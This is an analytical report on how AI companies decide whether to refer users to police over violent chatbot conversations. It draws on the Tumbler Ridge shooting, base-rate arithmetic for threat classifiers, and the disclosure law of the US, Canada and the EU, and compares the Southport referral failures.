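OpenAI's staff tried to settle the criteria for telling the police at a meeting in the summer of 2025, where they discussed about ten cases. Investigators pressed for more referrals, while lawyers wanted more privacy for users. Some employees complained that the company put users' privacy ahead of public safety.

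Ten cases are enough to show where people disagree. According to Mint, the Texas teenager had uploaded a picture of himself with a gun and a map of his school, which supplied a means and a target but no date. Under the criteria O'Leary described, a missing date should no longer be enough to rule out telling the police. His defenders could still argue that the whole exchange was role-play and the threat was therefore not credible.

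But ten cases are too few to show how often a rule is right. Suppose OpenAI had referred all ten users and later learned that five had real plans. The long-run share of correct referrals under the same rule could still plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

At the time of that meeting, OpenAI made roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to Mint's account. More than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 would mean more than 800 a year, at least about 27 times as many. Growth in the number of users can explain only a small part of this, because ChatGPT had already reached about a tenth of the world's adults by July 2025, and 27 times that number would exceed the world's adult population. Most of the rise must come from better detection, a lower threshold, more violent conversations per user or a different way of counting.

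The earlier and later figures may not cover the same kinds of case. The earlier one came from people who spoke to a newspaper, and the later one from a company post. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the post gave no breakdown by place or outcome.

Even a consistent count of referrals would not show whether the new threshold is better. Two hundred referrals could include 150 people planning violence or only 20, with the rest harmless. The count also leaves out everyone the company missed. OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to news reports about two cases as support. Rijo reports that in one of them, the Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The farmer denies guilt, so even this case, which OpenAI chose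 as an example, is not yet a confirmed success.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Even a careful system can send the police to many harmless people. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, and 1,200 of them, one in a million, are planning serious violence. A classifier that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would flag 1,080 planners and about 120,000 other people.

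Human reviewers then keep 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. The police receive 972 correct referrals and about 1,200 false ones, so 45% of the referrals are correct. The company misses 228 planners, 120 because the classifier never flags them and 108 because the reviewers dismiss the flags.

Odds make it easier to see where the 45% comes from. Before there is any evidence, the odds that a particular user is a planner are one to a million. A planner is 9,000 times as likely as anyone else to set off the classifier (90% divided by 0.01%). Once flagged, a planner is 90 times as likely as a harmless user to get past the reviewers (90% divided by 1%). Multiplying the three numbers gives the final odds:

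1/1,000,000 × 9,000 × 90 = 0.81

That is 81 planners for every 100 harmless people, so only 45% of referrals are correct. Most are wrong, even though the system is very accurate at both stages, because so few users are planners. If 12,000 users were planners, 89% of referrals would be correct, and if 120 were, about 7% would be. A company cannot determine the true number from its own logs, because many planners never mention their plans to a chatbot.

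The example makes two other favorable assumptions. The first is that each harmless user has only one chance of being falsely flagged. If the 0.01% rate applied to every conversation, and each person had 100 conversations a year, about 12 million harmless people would be flagged at least once. The second is that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the classifier's. In practice both read the same words, and a user who disguises a plan well enough to get past one may also get past the other.

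The company can lower its threshold at either stage. In the table, the stricter and looser reviewers work from the original classifier's flags, and in the last row the classifier changes as well. These figures are invented too.

| Threshold | Correct referrals | False referrals | Share correct | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter review: keeps 75% of true flags and 0.3% of false ones | 810 | 360 | 69% | 390 |
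| Original example | 972 | 1,200 | 45% | 228 |
| Looser review: keeps 97% of true flags and 5% of false ones | 1,048 | 6,000 | 15% | 152 |
| Looser review plus a looser classifier: catches 95% of planners and wrongly flags 0.05% of others | 1,106 | 30,000 | 4% | 94 |

Looser review finds 76 more planners than the original example but adds 4,800 false referrals, about 63 for each extra planner. Loosening the classifier as well finds another 58 planners but adds another 24,000 false referrals, more than 400 for each. At five minutes a flag, it also raises the reviewers' work from about 10,000 hours to 50,000. The number of false referrals per planner rises because the planners who say the most are relatively easy to find, and the last ones found write much like everyone else.

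### What a mistake costs

To choose between these rows, a company has to weigh the average good that a correct referral does, *B*, against the average harm that a mistaken one does, *C*. If *p* is the probability that a user is a real planner, a referral is expected to do more good than harm when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a correct referral does 50 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the break-even probability is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

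The company should apply this test to the extra people whom a lower threshold would add, because the average over all referrals overstates how many of them are real planners. Looser review adds 4,876 referrals to the original example, and 76 of them, about 1.6%, concern real planners. That is just below the 2% break-even point, so the company should keep the original threshold. If a correct referral did 200 times as much good as a mistaken one did harm, the break-even point would fall to about 0.5%, and looser review would be justified. If it did only four times as much good, the break-even point would be 20%, and even the original threshold would be too low.

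Although a life matters far more than an unpleasant hour with the police, *B* should not be set so high that almost everyone is referred. A single referral should be credited with only a fraction of the lives at stake in an attack. If one planner in 20 would attack, and the police would stop half of those, it would take 40 correct referrals to prevent one attack. *B* also falls as the number of referrals grows, because a police force that receives 30,000 reports cannot investigate them all properly.

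Wrongly flagging someone can do lasting harm. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that automatic reporting of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their child in the bath. He also pointed to people wrongly put on no-fly lists, who struggled to get their names removed.

Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warns in TechCentral.ie that biased training data could lead monitoring tools to flag minority groups more often. The same article raises the concern that people will stop using chatbots for mental-health support if they expect their thoughts to reach the police. That harm would extend to users whom the company never refers, so counting only mistaken police visits would leave it out.

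Despite all this, the calculation supports reporting Van Rootselaar, as the employees who raised it wanted. They had reviewed several days of her messages and thought the danger might be real. Even if they had put the chance at only 5%, that would have been well above a 2% threshold. The calculation does not support referring everyone who asks a chatbot for a violent story, because almost all of them are harmless.

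A better classifier can avoid part of this trade-off. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests with partner organisations, it flagged 48% fewer images and still found as many abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). If a classifier for violent plans improved as much, false referrals in the original example would fall from 1,200 to about 620, 61% of referrals would be right, and the company would miss no additional planners.

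Detection of violent plans is harder to improve in this way. A reviewer can usually tell whether an image shows abuse, so developers can collect reliable examples to train and test a classifier. Even an expert may be unable to tell from a conversation about violence whether the user has a real plan. The outcome may not show this either, because a police visit can stop a real plan and make the case look like a false alarm.

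### Patterns across conversations

TechCentral.ie reports that Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that a company can identify a credible threat only from behaviour across several sessions. He says current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist writing about a murder, or a scientist studying dangerous pathogens, from a person planning a crime. Barez's claim is expert opinion. OpenAI takes a similar view of patterns of behaviour but has published no figures that would test it.

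Van Rootselaar's second account fits the claim well. Many gun owners ask about magazines and accessories, many writers ask for violent scenes, and many unhappy people talk to chatbots about suicide. Far fewer people do all three, and even fewer also upload photographs of weapon parts they have made. A reviewer who saw only the September photograph might have taken the user for a hobbyist, but one who also saw the massacre stories would have had much better reason to worry.

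A new kind of warning sign should change a reviewer's mind more than a repeat of an earlier one. Suppose that planners are 100 times as likely as other users to ask for a massacre story and 100 times as likely to upload a picture of a home-made gun part. If the two habits are unrelated among harmless users, someone who does both is 10,000 times as likely to be a planner, and a starting chance of one in a million becomes about one in a hundred. A second question about the same gun part adds much less, because a hobbyist who asks one such question will probably ask several. Similarly, an enthusiastic writer may ask for ten violent stories.

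The Texas case is a reason not to trust patterns too much. The teenager's chats, map and photographs also formed a worrying pattern, but no known violence followed. Knowing about the attack also makes Van Rootselaar's earlier chats look like preparation. A fair test of whether such patterns predict violence would have to include users whose histories looked just as bad but who never hurt anyone.

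OpenAI could run such a test on its old cases by giving one group of reviewers only the flagged conversation and another the user's full history, hiding the outcomes from both, and letting each make the same number of referrals. If the second group picked out more of the people who later proved dangerous, Barez would have good evidence for his claim. Known outcomes are an imperfect guide, since people can abandon plans in private, but the comparison would be much more informative than another discussion of ten cases.

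Using the full history means that reviewers read more private material about people who are mostly harmless, and that the company has to keep it for longer. A sensible compromise would be to open the wider history only after a serious flag. The method also fails if the company can't connect a user's accounts. Reviewers looking at Van Rootselaar's second account had no link to the June ban, which was probably the most important fact about her.

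### Lower thresholds for milder steps

Much of the difficulty comes from treating the police as the only people a company can tell. The break-even probability depends on how much harm a mistake does, so a company can justify a milder step on weaker evidence. Refusing a question about weapons does very little harm to a user who poses no danger, and having a trained reviewer look more closely does somewhat more because it intrudes on the user's privacy. Sending armed officers to someone's door requires much stronger evidence than either.

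OpenAI's measures of October 2026 partly follow this logic. According to Bot Mutiny, when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will respond more cautiously to questions whose answers could be misused. The company is also working to apply these limits to users it believes are under 18, even when they show no sign of violent intent. It has not defined the warning signs, so outsiders cannot judge how low the threshold is.

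AI companies could also alert a user's family. Since July 2026, OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Van Rootselaar had described herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental-health problems, according to the judge who ordered the release of her logs. Parents may know whether there is a gun in the house and whether their child has been writing a horror story for school. But an alert does nothing if the family never linked the accounts, and it can be dangerous if the parents are possible victims, as in the case of Van Rootselaar, who shot her mother and brother before she went to the school.

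## What the law allows, requires and forbids a company to disclose

According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), OpenAI did not break any Canadian statute when it decided in June 2025 not to report Van Rootselaar, and it would not have broken any US statute if she had lived in the United States. Reporting her would probably have been lawful too. Privacy law in both countries allows a company to disclose a threat to life but does not require it to. The European Union comes closer to requiring a report, and plaintiffs in dozens of lawsuits are now asking a US court to recognise a duty to report that Congress has not enacted.

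### Permission to disclose in an emergency

The main US statute is the Stored Communications Act, which generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from disclosing their contents. In an emergency, however, a company may give contents to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It can do so without a warrant or a request from the police.

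Until 2002, this exception applied only if a company reasonably believed there was an "immediate" danger, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010). Congress dropped the word "immediate" and now requires only a good-faith belief, which protects a company that is honestly mistaken. OpenAI's requirement of imminent harm is therefore stricter than the statute. But "emergency" and "without delay" still imply urgency, and a company that reported a vague threat months ahead might have to defend its judgement.

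Other exceptions fit chatbots less well. A company may give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but a developer that runs classifiers to find threats can hardly claim it found them inadvertently. The Act also allows disclosure with the consent of the sender or the intended recipient. If a court treated the developer as the recipient of what users type to its chatbot, the developer could consent to disclosure itself, even without an emergency.

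It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Its remote computing rule protects contents only if the company holds them solely to store or process them and has no authority to use them for other services. A developer whose terms let it train models on chats may fall outside that rule. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI cited the Act to try to keep Van Rootselaar's logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December 2026 that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT or to the second account, as Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports. Another court could decide differently after hearing a fuller argument. If the Act does not apply, a developer needs no emergency exception to call the police, and users lose a federal limit on what the developer can tell the government about them when there is no emergency.

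The emergency exception does not clearly allow a US company to report a user abroad to foreign police such as the RCMP, because the Act defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local body. In the Brazilian farmer's case, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information on.

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA, 2000), allows disclosure in two relevant situations. A company may give information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit. In an emergency that threatens anyone's life, health or security, it may tell any person who needs the information, such as a hospital, a crisis team or the possible victim. The US emergency exception covers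 these recipients only if they belong to a government body.

A company that discloses under the emergency route must inform the user in writing without delay. The crime route has no such requirement, so a company that would rather not tell the user has a reason to describe its disclosure as a crime report.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no single emergency exception. A company needs a legal ground for any use of personal data, and three of the six grounds could fit a referral: a legal obligation to report, the protection of someone's vital interests, or a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not outweigh. Under the regulation's preamble, reporting a possible crime to the authorities counts as a legitimate interest, and a company should rely on another person's vital interests only when no other ground clearly fits.

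The GDPR requires an additional justification for processing health data, and protecting vital interests qualifies only if the person the data is about is incapable of consenting. A developer may therefore have a sound legal ground for sending the police a user's threat but none for sending the surrounding pages about depression.

Only the United States appears to require an official count of emergency disclosures. According to PolicyRisk, the Attorney General must tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received through these disclosures, and must summarise the reasons for disclosure in cases that ended without charges. That could be a useful record of false positives, but it leaves out what companies send directly to local police, such as the sheriff's office in Florida.

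### Duties to report

US law requires a company with actual knowledge of child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. A company with at least 100 million monthly users risks a fine of up to $850,000 for failing to report, and Van Dort notes that fines rise with further violations. The law does not require companies to search for the material or to monitor accounts.

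The law that requires providers to report to the CyberTipline defines a provider by the same two categories as the Stored Communications Act: electronic communication services and remote computing services. If ChatGPT fits neither category, the reporting duty, like the Act, may not apply to it. OpenAI still acts as though the law covers chatbots, and sends the CyberTipline more than 100,000 reports in half a year.

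No comparable federal duty exists for threats of violence. Van Dort proposes copying the child-abuse model. Companies would send serious threats to a tipline, and experts would decide which to pass to the police. However, "actual knowledge" is much harder to define for a planned attack than for an abusive image. A reviewer can recognize the image, which is itself evidence of a crime, but text about a massacre doesn't establish that the person who typed it is planning one.

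The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than US law. Article 18 covers hosting services, which store information at a user's request. When a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all relevant information available. If it cannot tell which country is concerned, it may notify the one where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency. According to Germany's federal criminal police office, the BKA, this duty has applied to hosting services of every size since February 2024.

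Article 18 applies when a company suspects a likely crime, which is a lower bar than OpenAI's standard of credible and imminent risk. Some of the employees who read Van Rootselaar's chats in June 2025 thought the chats pointed to real violence. If she had lived in Germany and Article 18 had covered ChatGPT, OpenAI's leaders would have struggled to explain why the employees' view did not count as a suspicion. A dark fantasy is not enough, because the article requires a suspected crime. Suicide is not an offence in Germany, so the BKA places it outside the duty but still accepts voluntary notices about it.

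The European Commission acknowledges in its questionnaire on Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in BSA's *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA*, that the article leaves room for interpretation about which offences count and what a company must send. The Commission collected views until January 2026, including on how to identify the right country to notify, according to its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026).

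It is also not settled whether Article 18 covers chatbots. Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, argues that they meet the definition of a hosting service because they store users' prompts at the users' request. In March 2026, the Act governed generative AI only inside very large platforms and search engines, and the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Kaun's argument fits users' prompts better than the chatbot's replies, which the company's own model produces, but a threat is normally in the prompts. A cautious developer would assume that the duty applies to saved chats.

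### The Tarasoff analogy

US common law generally imposes no duty to warn strangers about what somebody else may do. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who found him rational and let him go after he promised to avoid her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

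In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or ought to conclude, that a patient is likely to attack an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. California's current statute lets a therapist meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to, and four that recognise no such duty in any form.

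The police received a referral in Tarasoff's case, so a rule requiring only a call to the police would not have saved her. The case therefore offers only limited support for imposing such a rule on AI developers.

The therapist's duty depends on a special relationship with the patient, and Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, objects that a chatbot has no such relationship with its user under current law. According to TechCentral.ie, he thinks this makes it hard to hold OpenAI liable for failing to alert the police. The best reply is that the therapist's duty was also new when a court first recognised it. Lior thinks the principle can extend to new relationships, because it depends on special knowledge of a danger and responsibility for the person who poses it. A developer whose staff have read a user's messages, and who can cut off the user's access, has some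 of both. Still, Choi describes the present law correctly, and a user who accepts a website's terms has a much weaker relationship with the company than a patient has with a therapist.

Lior adds that a duty to warn may be easier to justify for an AI company than for a therapist, who has to break a professional confidence. This is only partly convincing, because many people tell a chatbot what they would tell a therapist, and weak legal protection does not make disclosing it less harmful.

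Some courts ask whether harm to the victim was foreseeable, while others require a closer link between the threat and a particular person. Poddar had named his victim, whereas Van Rootselaar had asked about a famous shopping mall, and OpenAI has told the court that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school she attacked. The Florida woman who named a sheriff's office might satisfy either test. Victims who sue have to show that the company owed a duty to them, so a missing name matters more in their lawsuits than it does under a duty to tell the police. The police can visit the person making the threat without knowing whom it concerns.

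Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University objects to such a duty because AI companies lack the expertise and accountability of therapists, who hold licences, train in assessing threats and answer to strict legal standards. But developers already decide which users to report without a licence, so her point can also support setting outside standards for those decisions. A law could require a company to have trained assessors read serious flags within a set time. Lior acknowledges that even trained therapists find violence hard to predict, so the law could judge the company on whether it carried out those reviews instead of on whether it predicted an attack correctly.

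The analogy is weakest on scale. A therapist with 50 patients who wrongly reported one patient in a thousand each year would make one mistake every 20 years, on average. A chatbot with 1.2 billion users and the same error rate would produce 1.2 million false reports a year.

In a shorter article, Lior proposes a limited duty that should arise only when an AI system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the flag, starting with the most serious and credible threats. This limit removes most of the problem of scale and fits the Tumbler Ridge case well. It also lets a court apply ordinary negligence law, asking whether the company knew of a danger and responded reasonably, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

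But the limited duty fits another of Lior's examples badly. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and never restricted it before the son, who had formed a romantic attachment to the Gemini chatbot, killed himself. If no person at Google read those flags, the duty would not have arisen. A developer could avoid the duty by having software close accounts without ever showing the chats to staff. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, but a safer rule would require the company to have someone read any sufficiently severe flag.

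### Should reporting be compulsory?

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, opposes a statutory duty to report. He accepts that Canadian law requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions, but argues that AI companies are in a different position because they would have to predict behaviour from fragments of language. Professional threat assessors also look at a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons. Diab points out that in Tumbler Ridge the police had that background and OpenAI did not.

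That example can support the opposite conclusion, because the police didn't have the chats. A company knows little about a user's life, which is a good reason for the police to treat its report as only one piece of information, but a much weaker reason for the company to withhold it.

Diab's warning about over-reporting is harder to answer. Suppose a law fined a company $850,000 for every real planner it failed to report, and each report cost the company $50 to file. Reporting would then save it money whenever the chance of a real plan exceeded about 1 in 17,000. The break-even point in the earlier example, which counted the harm to innocent users, was 1 in 51. The company would overwhelm the police with reports because it would bear almost none of the harm from a false one. A workable law would have to penalise companies for failing to review serious flags properly, but protect them when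 reasonable decisions, including decisions not to report, turn out badly.

Diab also fears that people will stop confiding in chatbots. He doubts that having an independent body sort the reports would help, since companies would still have to scan private conversations to produce them. He prefers voluntary standards that governments, police and health professionals negotiate with each developer. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, replies that companies which set their own thresholds face no consequences for getting them wrong. OpenAI's record partly supports both views. Its referrals rose at least 27-fold in about a year without a statute, but not every developer faces the same public pressure that OpenAI did after a massacre.

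A reporting law might change little if legislators copied the industry's wording. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor quoted by the Lethbridge Herald (2026), expected a legal minimum to resemble the policy OpenAI already had. She wanted companies to tell the police about real concerns for people's safety even when the danger is not imminent, but thought it would be difficult to draft such a rule narrowly.

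Giansante wrote in late May that Canada had no clear legal framework requiring AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, although the country's AI minister had said in April that all options were on the table. In the US, The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* describes a California law covering self-harm content on companion chatbots and a New York law on chatbots' interactions with children. As described there, neither law requires a company to report a planned attack.

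### Why compulsory scanning is different

Requiring a company to report what it already knows is much less intrusive than requiring it to search its users' chats. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, and it generally doesn't apply to a private company that scans chats for its own reasons. But if Congress ordered developers to scan every conversation, a court could treat them as agents of the government and the scan as a search of millions of people without a warrant or any suspicion. Defendants could then ask judges to exclude the chats from evidence, which might make some attackers harder to convict.

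The child-abuse law avoids much of this risk because it lets the company decide whether to search. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that federal rules allowed but did not require railways to carry out, because the government had encouraged the tests strongly enough to share responsibility for them. A statute that made developers liable for every threat they should have noticed might also make the government share responsibility for their searches, and Lior warns that an overly broad duty could violate the amendment.

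The objection is not conclusive, because users may have a weaker claim to privacy if a developer's terms tell them that staff can read their chats. Courts have not yet settled how much such terms weaken that claim for chatbot users. The civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes argues that mandatory monitoring could infringe fundamental constitutional rights as well as privacy. It could infringe freedom of speech, for example, because people may avoid lawful subjects or stop writing violent fiction if they know the state has ordered someone to monitor their chats.

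The EU sets a similar limit by statute. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act rules out any general obligation on companies to monitor what they store, so the reporting duty in Article 18 covers only what they become aware of. This protects users, but it also means that a company can reduce what it has to report by monitoring less.

### One referral in detail

If OpenAI had referred Van Rootselaar's account to the RCMP in June 2025, its aim of preventing a shooting would have been legitimate. The referral would arguably also have been necessary, because after banning her the company could no longer see her activity, but the danger remained. The remaining proportionality questions concern the details.

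The police would have needed the passages about gun violence from those several days, ChatGPT's replies and a short note on why reviewers were worried, but not her other chats. Anything she had written about her mental health is a harder case, because it is very private but would help an officer decide whom to bring on the visit. A one-sentence summary could help the officer more than pages of transcript.

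The BKA's minimum list under Article 18 is a sensible model for which identifiers to disclose. It includes the user name or account number, any user information the company holds, the internet address if available, the time of publication, and a reference number in case the police have questions. These details are enough to find someone, so the company can withhold payment records and unrelated conversations until the police obtain a warrant.

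The RCMP was the right recipient because it already held records on the household. The owner of the mall she had mentioned could have done little with her name except pass it on to others. If OpenAI had approached the RCMP through the FBI, it would also have had to ask what information the FBI would keep.

Neither the US nor the Canadian emergency exception limits how long a company can keep the material. In this case the attack came eight months after the ban, so deleting everything after 90 days would have destroyed the best way to recognise her second account. Keeping the flagged passages and identifiers for a year or two would be defensible, but the company should delete the rest of the history sooner. If the police find that a user poses no danger, their file should show that clearly, so that an old referral doesn't count against the user in a later background check.

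Telling the user about a disclosure to police is the most difficult part. Notice before a police visit could have led her to hide weapons or act sooner, although the ban had already revealed that someone had noticed her activity. Under PIPEDA's emergency route, OpenAI would have had to write to her without delay, but under the crime route it would never have had to tell her. A better rule would let the police visit first and then require the company to notify the user in writing within days, unless the police gave a specific reason to wait.

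### The lawsuits over failure to warn

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived the Tumbler Ridge shooting with severe injuries, first sued OpenAI in British Columbia. In April 2026 her lawyers dropped that case and took the families' claims to California. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026), they did this because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and relatives of a child killed in British Columbia can often recover nothing.

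Teachers, students and a principal also sued OpenAI on 2 September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), they allege that the company's safety team recommended a referral and that its leaders vetoed it in a "conscious decision". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not prioritise safety. British Columbia sued later that month, also alleging that leaders had rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins in Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

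OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia, arguing that they concern the province's own police, schools, mental-health care and firearms rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province disagrees, pointing out that the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). If the cases move, the victims would face Canadian limits on damages and could find it harder to rely on *Tarasoff*, a California precedent.

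In November, OpenAI also disputed the claims themselves. By then there were 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The company argued that it had no duty to warn the police, that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with chatbots.

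OpenAI is right that it is not a therapist, but a court could still recognise a separate duty for developers. The free-speech argument seems stronger against claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar than against the claim that employees read her messages and the company called nobody. The plaintiffs may find causation hardest to prove, because they must persuade a court that a call in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack the following February by someone the police already knew.

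The court is due to unseal the logs on 8 December, with some material redacted, including instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had argued that releasing them could harm the RCMP's investigation, but the judge noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews. On 17 December the court will hear OpenAI's request to move the cases.

Suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise the same legal question on different facts. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company asked the court in late November to dismiss the amended claims. A failure-to-warn claim is harder to make if nobody at the company had read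 the chats, so a win for OpenAI in Florida would not settle the Tumbler Ridge cases.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's court, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The cases could change how OpenAI designs and advertises ChatGPT without deciding whether it must ever call the police.

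Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users also filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in September, alleging that it misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. A court could accept both this claim and the families' claims, which would require OpenAI to act on the dangers its reviewers find and be more open with users about who reads their conversations.

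## What happens after a referral

A company that refers a user gives the police some alarming messages and whatever it knows about the account. The police have to find the person, judge the danger and choose a response. An email address or phone number may match a police record. If not, officers can ask an internet provider which customer was using the connection when the user wrote the message. This often identifies a household rather than a person, and a user who routes traffic through another computer can hide the household too.

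Once officers have a name, they can compare the report with earlier visits, convictions and gun licences, and ask schools, social workers and doctors what they know. They may then arrest the person, talk to them at home, pass the case to another service or do nothing.

The Southport case shows in unusual detail what can go wrong after a referral. On 29 July 2024, Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, north-west England, and tried to kill eight other children and two adults. The warnings about him came from a helpline and his schools, but they passed through many of the same offices that would receive a warning from an AI company.

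### A warning that reached the police the same day

In October 2019, at age 13, Rudakubana told Childline, a confidential helpline for children, that he wanted to kill a pupil who he believed had bullied him. According to the Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026), he first contacted Childline on 5 October. Two days later he mentioned taking a knife to school for this purpose, and Childline told the National Crime Agency the same day. The agency informed the Lancashire police, and two constables visited his home that night. He admitted carrying a knife to school about ten times and said he would have used it if things with the pupil had reached a certain point.

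The referral itself seems to have gone about as well as it could have. The officers told his school, which searched him the next morning, and they sent a high-risk report to the safeguarding hub, which sorts such reports for several public services. Lancashire Constabulary (2025) told the inquiry that the police side of the hub alerted social care, health and education because of the risk to others as well as to him.

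After that, the case slowed down. The council gave it to an early-help service for families. Merseyside Police had to record the knife offence because the school was in its area, but Lancashire Police closed its own log on 9 December without a crime number from Merseyside. Lancashire's children's mental-health service declined to see him because his family doctor was in a different district. The Acorns School, which took him after his old school excluded him, warned on 4 December that he could "fall through the cracks" and that a serious incident was possible. A week later he took a taxi to his old school with a hockey stick and a kitchen knife. He could not reach the boy he wanted to kill, so he attacked another pupil.

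### How Prevent and Channel work

The Acorns School had also referred him to Prevent, a government programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Its early-intervention scheme, Channel, is Britain's main model of joint case management for such people. Local panels bring several agencies together to agree on a plan for one person. Anderson (2025), in *Lessons for Prevent*, a review he wrote as interim Prevent commissioner, describes the route to a panel:

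1. A police intelligence unit checks the referral against police records, partly to avoid interfering with a live investigation.
2. A counter-terrorism case officer assesses the referral.
3. A supervisor closes the case or lets the officer gather more information. Current guidance favours going on if there is reasonable suspicion of even a minor Prevent issue.
4. The officer collects what other agencies know and decides, with the supervisor, whether the case is suitable for Channel.
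5. The panel decides whether to offer support, such as a mentor who can challenge the person's ideology.

Most referrals never reach a panel. In 2023–24 the police judged 87% unsuitable for Channel and directed most of those to other services. Since 2015 the police have assessed more than 66,000 referrals and panels have considered more than 12,850 cases, about one in five, according to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026). A screening mistake by the police can matter more than a mistake by a panel, because nobody else in the programme may ever look at the case.

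The police closed all three of Rudakubana's referrals at this stage. The first referral from The Acorns School described his knife-carrying and his searches for violent material. The officer found no terrorism concern, although she considered him extremely vulnerable. In February 2021 the school reported social media posts praising Colonel Gaddafi's regime in Libya, and in April it reported his interest in a terrorist attack in London. The police treated these two reports as separate questions about ideology, although together with the knives and the attack at his old school, they suggested a boy preoccupied with violence.

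A case that reaches a panel can also fail. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021, had entered Channel after his school referred him in 2014. He met his mentor once and hid his beliefs, and the further meetings the police had commissioned never took place. Anderson doubts that even faultless handling would have been certain to prevent a murder seven years later.

### What the Southport Inquiry found

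Sir Adrian Fulford, who chairs the inquiry, considers its most important finding to be that no agency took responsibility for the danger Rudakubana posed to other people. The Lancashire police repeatedly treated their work as finished once they had sent a report to the safeguarding hub, and they did not routinely hear what anyone did with it. The forensic mental-health service closed his case without a structured assessment of the risk to others. Fulford called the result a "merry-go-round" of referrals, assessments and closures.

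Agencies also lost important facts as the case moved between them. A youth justice worker rated Rudakubana's risk of causing serious harm as medium in March 2020, apparently without knowing that he had said he intended to use the knives. By December a colleague had reduced it to low.

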